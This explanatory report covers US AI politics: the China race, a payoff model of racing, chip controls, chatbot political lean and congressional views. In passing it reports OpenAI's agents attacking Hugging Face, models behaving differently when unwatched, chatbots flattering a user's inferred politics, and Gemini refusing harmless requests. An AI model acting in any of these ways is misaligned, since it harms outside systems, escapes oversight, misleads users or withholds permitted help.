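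Dean Ball disliked the government's first moves. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him calling the White House's handling of Anthropic's Mythos model "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes him as "fairly confident" that Trump's June order was a mistake. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he objected that intelligence agencies would test models against secret standards. But he was interested in letting companies coordinate a narrow slowdown without breaking antitrust law.

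Ball later signed an open letter on "pacing" frontier AI. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him explaining that he wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. In 2025 he had written that "every month matters" in the competition with China, but by September 2026 he was telling Berruezo (2026) that *We should not think about AI as a race*. He now works for OpenAI, which might benefit from a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI has gone further than Ball has, with Lehane (2026) asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

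In February 2026, Weil was still recommending strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), but that was five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Thierer, Cowen, Hanson and Chilson do not appear to have publicly reversed their positions since the attack, and Cato still opposed a national ban on data centers after the midterms.

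## Does competition with China unite or divide the parties on AI risk?

Competition with China has united many Republicans and Democrats in Congress in support of keeping advanced AI chips from China. They agree much less on whether American developers should slow down or accept more rules. Fear of falling behind can lead a politician to favor building faster with fewer rules, or to favor denying China chips, protecting American labs from spies and negotiating limits.

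On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan energy-permitting bill and presented it as a way to compete with China, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. His officials expect it to allow more data centers. The same day, Republican Senator Tim Scott agreed to let three restrictions on chip sales into the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

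### How the race argument produced rival strategies

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI. The commission's plan still combined federal investment, restrictions on China and negotiation. It recommended increasing federal spending on nonmilitary AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, getting allies to help keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, and seeking promises from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

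In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This extended a policy from Trump's first term, when he restricted the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that stayed within Biden's limits until he tightened them a year later. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had H800s, which it used to train a model that surprised American companies. The controls did not stop DeepSeek, but they evidently hurt it, since its founder said in 2024 that the chip restrictions, not money, were his company's problem.

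In November 2024 another bipartisan body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. The government would give leading AI and cloud companies long-term contracts and treat their work as a defense priority. Critics replied that the commission offered little evidence of a similar Chinese program. If China had no such program, an American one could start a race between the two countries.

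*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplied training data. The three argue that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it. They expect a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable the attempt by hacking it or even attacking its data centers. Under their strategy, governments would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and build more chips at home.

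This deterrence depends on each country knowing how far along the other is. Satellite images can show a large data center but not a better training method being used inside it. A government could therefore attack too early, or too late to prevent its rival from copying the finished model elsewhere.

### When does racing pay?

Suppose the United States and China each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. If either races, there is also a probability $p$ of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 20. In each cell below, the American payoff comes first.

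| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | $6,\;6$ | $-20p,\;10-20p$ |
| **United States races** | $10-20p,\;-20p$ | $5-20p,\;5-20p$ |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, because it gains 5 and faces the same danger either way. If China slows, racing is better only when

$$10-20p>6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<0.2$$

When $p$ is below 0.2, each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet both would be better off if both slowed. At $p=0.1$, for example, each gets 3 if both race and 6 if both slow.

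Above 0.2, neither country gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But mutual racing is stable too, since a country that slowed alone would lose 5 and still face the disaster. The outcome depends on trust. If $q$ is the probability that the other country slows, slowing is the better choice when

$$q\geq\frac{5}{1+20p}$$

At $p=0.3$, a country would need to be about 71% sure of its rival. At $p=0.5$, 45% would be enough.

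The threshold depends on how bad the disaster is. If the loss is $L$ instead of 20, the threshold is $4/L$, so a disaster ten times worse lowers it from 20% to 2%. A hawk and a safety advocate could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still choose opposite policies, if the hawk expects AI accidents to resemble industrial accidents and the advocate expects human extinction.

Denying China chips could make it safer for the United States to slow down. Suppose that, before counting the disaster, slowing alone gave the United States a payoff of 3 instead of 0, because China couldn't get as far ahead. At $p=0.3$, the trust in China that the United States would need to slow down would fall from 71% to 50%. But China could also take the restrictions as proof that the United States intends to win, and trust the United States less.

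In the example, the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than 25 percentage points, perhaps because both countries would skip tests, a country would do better to slow down alone than to join the race. An advocate of acceleration must therefore argue that the added danger is small, or that being behind is worse than it is in the example.

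### Chips bring the parties together

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues describe. Huang and David Sacks argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would give the market to Huawei. Opponents answer that those developers lack computing power more than anything else.

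Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released AI chip licensing records on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) counts requests to sell 3.4 million chips. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* reports that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of those chips, about a quarter, and that the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, supported the release.

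Approvals for Tencent and its subsidiary came to about 150,000 H200 chips. Each can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so together they could perform about $1.5\times10^{20}$. Biden's AI order had required companies to report any cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second.

But the records list the orders as "not shipped", as Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders anyway, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is awkward for both sides, because Chinese companies did not rush to depend on Nvidia and the approvals had not given them the computing power that opponents feared.

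Congress had tried to limit these sales before. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed giving American customers first choice of AI chips, but Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop his measure from the defense bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the next defense bill, and Beijing objected that the measures would threaten global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

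| Bill | Main effect, as Eastland describes it |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, and aims to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips remotely |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track exported AI chips or monitor inventories |
| Match Act | Further restricts sales of chipmaking equipment and seeks the same from allies |

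A scandal then weakened Nvidia's influence. On October 29, The New York Times reported that American officials suspected someone close to Huang, a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies it. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for his return. During those weeks, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. Both parties' House leaders supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

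This coalition had been working on the bills for months before the scandal, but the scandal may have made the difference, since Nvidia had defeated a similar effort a year earlier. At Huang's Senate hearing on December 3, members of both parties accused him of endangering national security, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Huang said he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Warren asking "why our government let him do that".

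Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final defense package, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland says the ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues describe a November version as permanent. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, which makes him less likely to veto the package over that provision.

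The dispute over chips has therefore been less between the parties than between Congress and the White House, and Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have also disagreed within the administration. Warren can support the bills because she distrusts Nvidia, and Banks because he wants American companies served first, so neither has to believe that AI could kill everyone. Safety advocates can support chip controls too, because a larger American lead would leave more time for testing. But the three bills only cover who gets chips and chipmaking equipment, so an American developer could use that extra time to build a more dangerous model.

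### Talking to Beijing

Presidents of both parties have also negotiated with China over AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The usefulness of such a channel was easier to see after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a government that detects an attack by an escaped AI system needs a quick way to find out whether the other government ordered it.

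The channel is part of a new dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. This agreement is broader than Biden's but harder to check, because software can choose a target long before an officer approves the attack.

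Neither country has agreed to slow down. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that at the same Shenzhen meetings, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent still calls an American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In the two-country example, sharing test methods could bring the governments' estimates of $p$ closer, and honest incident reports could build some trust. A slowdown would also require each country to verify what the other was training. The tracking in the Chip Security Act could help by showing where chips are, but it would not show what anyone is using them for.

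Denying China chips and negotiating with it can also interfere with each other. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip restrictions and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, so the dispute hasn't ended the talks.

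### Does the China argument persuade voters?

Trump's voters tended to put America's lead first in the Politico poll, so the argument fits what many of them believe. But the poll doesn't show that hearing the argument changed their minds, since they may already have been hawkish about China.

An earlier Gallup survey suggests that most voters don't see a lead as a reason to abandon safety rules. In spring 2025, 80% of adults, including about eight in ten Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work, so the sponsor cared about competition with China. But Gallup, like Fox News in its question on careful development, didn't tell respondents that going slower might let China win.

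After the midterms, some strategists said that Trump's message about beating China had failed. Miller and colleagues quote Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, who said it "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. She pointed to polls and election results on AI and data centers, but neither isolates the effect of the China message. Republicans also lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

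Joynes could still be right about swing voters. A speech about China doesn't address worries about a data center's noise or its effect on electricity bills, even among voters who want America to stay ahead. The same speech could reassure committed Republicans, who would vote for the party anyway. A pollster could separate these effects by showing the China argument to a random half of respondents, asking everyone about the same safety rule, and comparing the two halves' answers within each party.

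## Is AI safety censorship or a Democratic project, as some conservatives charge?

Most leading chatbots lean left by default, partly because of choices their companies made. But keeping a powerful model under human control is a different task from shaping its political answers, so evidence of a lean doesn't make safety work censorship. Some evidence also supports the charge that AI safety is a Democratic project, mostly evidence about who funds the work and who does it. The charge describes safety advocates' goals less well, because Republicans have sponsored some of their bills and Democrats have blocked others.

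### Gemini's images and the House inquiries

In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini to draw popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, and it often drew them as women or people of color. It also drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a football player may not want the same ethnicity every time, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

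Critics were right that Google had built a value judgment into its product without telling users. But Google did not intend the model to produce images of Black Nazis. The model applied what it had learned in training to situations its makers hadn't considered, which is a small, public example of the alignment problem.

In December 2024, staff for Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025, Jordan asked 16 technology companies for their communications with Biden officials.

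Jordan had some reason to ask. Mark Zuckerberg had told him in 2024 that Biden officials pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 included testing for bias. But asking a company to test for bias is very different from telling it how to depict a pope, and Google's own explanation accounts for the images without government pressure.

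### How training can give a model a political lean

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to give answers that people like. In the second stage, human raters compare pairs of answers. A common method gives each answer a score $r$, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

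The developer then trains the model to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from its earlier behavior. If it was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the ideal result is

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}=\left(\frac{P(a\succ b)}{P(b\succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each answer and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more liberal of two answers, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The ratio is $1.5^5\approx7.6$, so the model gives the liberal answer about 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, even if no rater or engineer meant to promote a party.

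Written rules can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding its model, Claude, for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A company could use the same technique to reward partisan answers. It can also put instructions in a system prompt, the text a model reads before a conversation starts.

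Some of the lean may come from the text that models are trained on. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Ceron and colleagues found that most of the political content in the English training data they studied was left-leaning, in both stages of training. In a 2024 study, David Rozado found that models trained only to predict text scored near the political center, though their answers were often incoherent, while finished chatbots scored on the left. The second stage, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, probably adds to the lean, but neither study shows how much of the lean developers intended.

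Developers use the same methods to shape a model's political answers and to keep it under control. They can reward it for refusing to help with a bioweapon, or for stopping when a person tells it to. But a model can meet one goal and fail the other. It could give perfectly balanced answers on abortion and still break into other companies' computers. More conservative views would not have made the agents that attacked Hugging Face any safer. An obedient model could also repeat its owner's propaganda.

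The two problems also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can read a chatbot's answers on gun control and complain, but a model that behaves well in tests might act differently when it has more freedom.

Still, conservatives have a reasonable worry about alignment. If researchers learn to make models do exactly what their developers intend, developers will find it easier to use them to spread their politics. Alignment in this sense would not settle who gets to choose a model's values.

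### What studies of lean have found

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary people to judge chatbots' answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings of 24 models by 10,007 Americans, across 30 political topics. Harrison (2025) writes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in those of seven.

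People saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, with about four times the slant of Google's. They considered Google's models the most neutral, though conservatives had mocked the company over Gemini's images a year earlier. xAI's models seemed the second most left-leaning, even though its owner, Elon Musk, had promised an alternative to "woke" AI.

This study measured how readers perceived the answers. Hall acknowledges that people may see a true statement as slanted or a false one as neutral. But many of the questions were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and facts alone could not settle those.

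A newer study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measured approval instead. It recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and group people by their position on each issue, not by party.

| Answers from | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
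|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Only Grok's default answers were equally popular with liberals and conservatives, because liberals liked them less than GPT's. Conservatives liked them no better than GPT's and gave their highest average approval to Claude.

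Telling GPT to present both sides raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. Companies could therefore reduce the lean on most issues with little loss of liberal approval. Abortion was an exception, since conservatives approved of balanced answers far less than of answers that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

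Other measures rank the models differently. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American voters on 46 policy questions and placed every model on the Democratic side, with Grok the most conservative on average. Anthropic tested whether models helped equally well with opposing requests, such as essays for and against the same policy. Gemini scored 97%, Grok 96%, Claude Sonnet 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 66%. Anthropic used Claude as the main grader, a conflict of interest, but a check with GPT-5 as the grader gave broadly similar results. These results don't contradict the others, because a model can help both sides equally when asked and still lean left when nobody specifies a side.

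### Do the models guess who is asking?

For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires in April 2026. All six leaned left. The researchers then repeated 500 of the most partisan questions, but began each with a sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

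When the user gave no introduction, the six models' answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents on 70% to 77% of the questions. That range rose to 85% to 93% when a "progressive Democrat" asked and fell to 14% to 43% when a "conservative Republican" asked, which put all six models on the Republican side.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a liberal answer. In 75% of cases, the models picked the answer Democrats favor when asked which one this questioner wanted to hear. In a separate test, the models nearly always guessed that the questioner was a researcher, pollster or academic.

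This makes the lean look less like a fixed ideology and more like flattery, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as an instruction to sound conservative. The answers also moved much further right than left partly because a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three-quarters of questions has little room to move left. When the questioner claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree, the answers moved only slightly to the right.

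*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, which adapted its answers to a user's apparent politics. When users gave no sign of their politics, its answers were most like those it gave to people on the left. A conservative who mentions his politics may therefore get conservative answers. Adapting answers this way is hard to call censorship, but it makes ChatGPT a poor way to learn the truth.

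The evidence supports the claim that most chatbots lean left by default, but it doesn't show that their makers set out to suppress conservative views or that research on controlling AI caused the lean. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of it comes from training data, raters' preferences, written rules or the models' inferences about their users.

### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order on the models that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", he said at the signing, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The text of the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes the Gemini images without naming Google. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

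- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models should not slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

Under the last exception, a company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so the order allows a model with a declared political slant. The order also does not cover models that companies sell to buyers other than the federal government.

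The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out the details and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to change their buying procedures. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of political bias tests. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can cancel the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor must pay for removing the model. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

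The rules don't define how much bias is too much. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, objects that the administration hasn't explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, adds that vendors can test their own models, and that agencies need to update existing contracts only where "practicable". Her organization had complained to the budget office about Grok, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is an interested party, but her example is a fair test of whether officials would enforce neutrality against a model that isn't "woke".

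The order also gives companies a reason to adjust their models to please officials, which is what Jordan accused Biden of encouraging. Fortune (2025) describes AI companies trying to adapt to the new rules as complaints of bias become a business risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Claude's respect for "traditional values and institutions" as a concession to current political demands. The publicity may be such a concession, but Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. A government may choose what software it buys, so the order is not censorship in itself. It becomes more worrying if companies protect their federal contracts by changing the versions that everyone uses.

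Trump and Biden both objected to "bias" in AI but meant nearly opposite things. According to Brookings, Biden was concerned about discrimination, while Trump described that concern as "toxic" ideology. Their voters may disagree less. In a March 2024 survey for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate the importance of four goals for an AI service from 1 to 7.

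| Goal | United States | Germany | Did Americans who lean Democratic rate it higher than other Americans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 | No significant difference |
| Blocking illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | No significant difference |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 | No significant difference |
| Promoting "positive societal values" | 4.55 | 4.43 | Yes, by 0.26 |

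In the two countries combined, supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated all four goals higher than other people did. The comparisons in the last column hold ideology constant, which hides some of the political difference. Even with party held constant, the most conservative Americans rated reducing bias about two-thirds of a point lower than the most liberal did. But Americans' ratings of blocking dangerous content did not differ significantly by party or ideology. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this goal "safety", but it covers what a chatbot may say, not whether people can control it.

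### Who pays for AI safety?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and considers an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Moskovitz has also given tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats win presidential elections and was an early investor in Anthropic.

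Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Lawmakers with few technical staff may rely heavily on a fellow who knows the subject, so a donor who funds the fellows can influence which risks those lawmakers hear about. But Horizon places fellows with both parties, and they work for the offices that accept them. Politico also found that technology companies were helping to fund other AI fellows in the Senate.

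Anthropic has hired several former Biden officials, including Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI; Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council; and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in the Obama White House, will run its global affairs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported Kamala Harris in 2024.

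It is fair to say that the movement's main donor and its favorite company lean Democratic, but its funding history is more mixed. Peter Thiel, a longtime Republican donor, helped fund Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute in its early years. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and signed its call for a pause in 2023, the year before he became Trump's biggest donor.

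Musk also supported California's best-known AI safety bill in 2024, while Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Later that year two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined Democrats and an independent in proposing federal oversight of AI's most extreme risks. Hawley, Obernolte and Fiefia have since sponsored their own bills. These positions are evidence against the charge that AI safety is a project to help Democrats.

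Republicans hold some prominent roles in the field too. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who once organized for the Tea Party, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. Former Republican congressman Chris Stewart helped found the Public First network.

Political donation records offer only limited evidence of how AI safety researchers lean. Federal law requires campaigns to report the employer and occupation of people who give more than $200. Someone could count donations by Anthropic's staff, but the title "research scientist" doesn't show whether a person works on safety. Many researchers also give nothing or aren't American citizens. If most of those who do donate gave to Democrats, that would be weak evidence of a party project, because most technology workers who donate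 also give to Democrats.

Surveys of effective altruists have found roughly seven in ten on the left or center-left and a few percent on the right. Safety organizations that recruit from this movement may therefore misunderstand conservatives or choose arguments that put them off. But a researcher's politics don't determine whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Other people can repeat the tests for that ability, and Trump's officials have been running some of them.

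### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is more about greed than partisanship, since a company can try to shape regulation to its advantage under either party.

Anthropic could benefit from rules that require what it already does, and it gains customers if people think of it as the responsible developer. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, not to the startups that Sacks said he was defending. A startup that grew large enough to face them could afford the paperwork. The regulatory capture argument would be stronger against a law that required every new developer to get a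 license.

Nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's leaders want regulation out of fear, self-interest or both. But a selfish company may still support a good law, so Amodei's critics and supporters can agree that a rule should be judged by its effects.

### The administration's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that connected political bias with safety restrictions. It told the military not to use models with ideological "tuning" or models whose usage policies limit lawful military operations. New contracts would have to allow "any lawful use".

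Anthropic already sold Claude to the military, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop these limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He argued that AI could assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

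The Pentagon said it had no plans to use AI for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide how the military operates. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say in who runs Anthropic. However, the government could have bought a different model, as it does when it dislikes any other supplier's terms.

Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract still protected against mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The two companies stated similar concerns and differed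 mainly over whether existing law was enough protection.

Anthropic sued in March. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary order blocking the government's actions, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for the company's public criticism of the Pentagon. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

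In this dispute, "woke" had little to do with Claude's political answers. Hegseth used supply-chain laws, not Trump's order on biased models, and the procurement rules don't cover national-security systems anyway. Anthropic's two limits aren't obviously left-wing, since many libertarians and populist conservatives also fear government surveillance. But Amodei added to the impression of a partisan fight when he said, in a leaked message to staff, that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't donated to Trump or praised him as one would a dictator. He later apologized for the message's tone, and in September Anthropic joined Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety.

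## What do members of Congress believe about catastrophic AI risk, and what do elections reward?

Some members of both parties take catastrophic AI risk seriously, but more of them are Democrats than Republicans. Republicans who expect very powerful AI more often worry that China will build it first. The 2026 elections gave members little reason to side with the AI industry, but they are weak evidence that voters reward politicians for worrying about catastrophe.

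### How can anyone tell what a member believes?

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but members risk almost nothing by making them and often make them in response to the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as an Anthropic researcher, said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, Democratic Senator Mark Kelly responded that week by saying Washington needed to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

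Leaders may also have reasons to speak more boldly than they legislate. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called that month for "decisive congressional action immediately". *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program, built by one of Jeffries's staff, that recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested he avoid echoing Coxon, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, so its advice is not evidence of his views.

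Hearing questions can reveal how well a member understands the subject, although staff write many of them. In May 2023, Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Two years later, Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill on loss of control of AI, so his 2023 question is weak evidence of what he believes now.

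Sponsoring a bill commits a member to specific rules, but sponsors know that most bills die. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Votes would be better evidence of members' beliefs, because members must choose a side in public. But Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". The Senate's 99–1 vote on the moratorium concerned state laws, and its margin understated how divided senators were.

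### Three counts of members' views

In June 2026, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* classified about 255 members based on their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, and fewer than 15% were positive.

NOTUS emailed every member to check its labels. Democratic offices objected to the label "critical" so often that about a dozen members moved out of that category, which lowered the Democratic share by about nine points. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive." The parties' positions are clearly different, but many Democrats don't want to be known as opponents of AI.

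This count covers AI in general, so a senator could count as positive for wanting faster permits for data centers, or as critical for worrying about privacy, without having any view on extinction. Roe (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, looked at catastrophe more directly, using one language model to search for members' statements and another to score how seriously members took artificial general intelligence, extinction and competition with China. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members.

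Roe found about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, with no obvious party split, but most of those who worried most about extinction were Democrats. Roe listed 11 members on the Democratic side, including Bernie Sanders, and 10 Republicans. By Roe's labels, 10 of the 11 showed at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the 10 Republicans. The other six Republicans were mainly concerned about losing to China.

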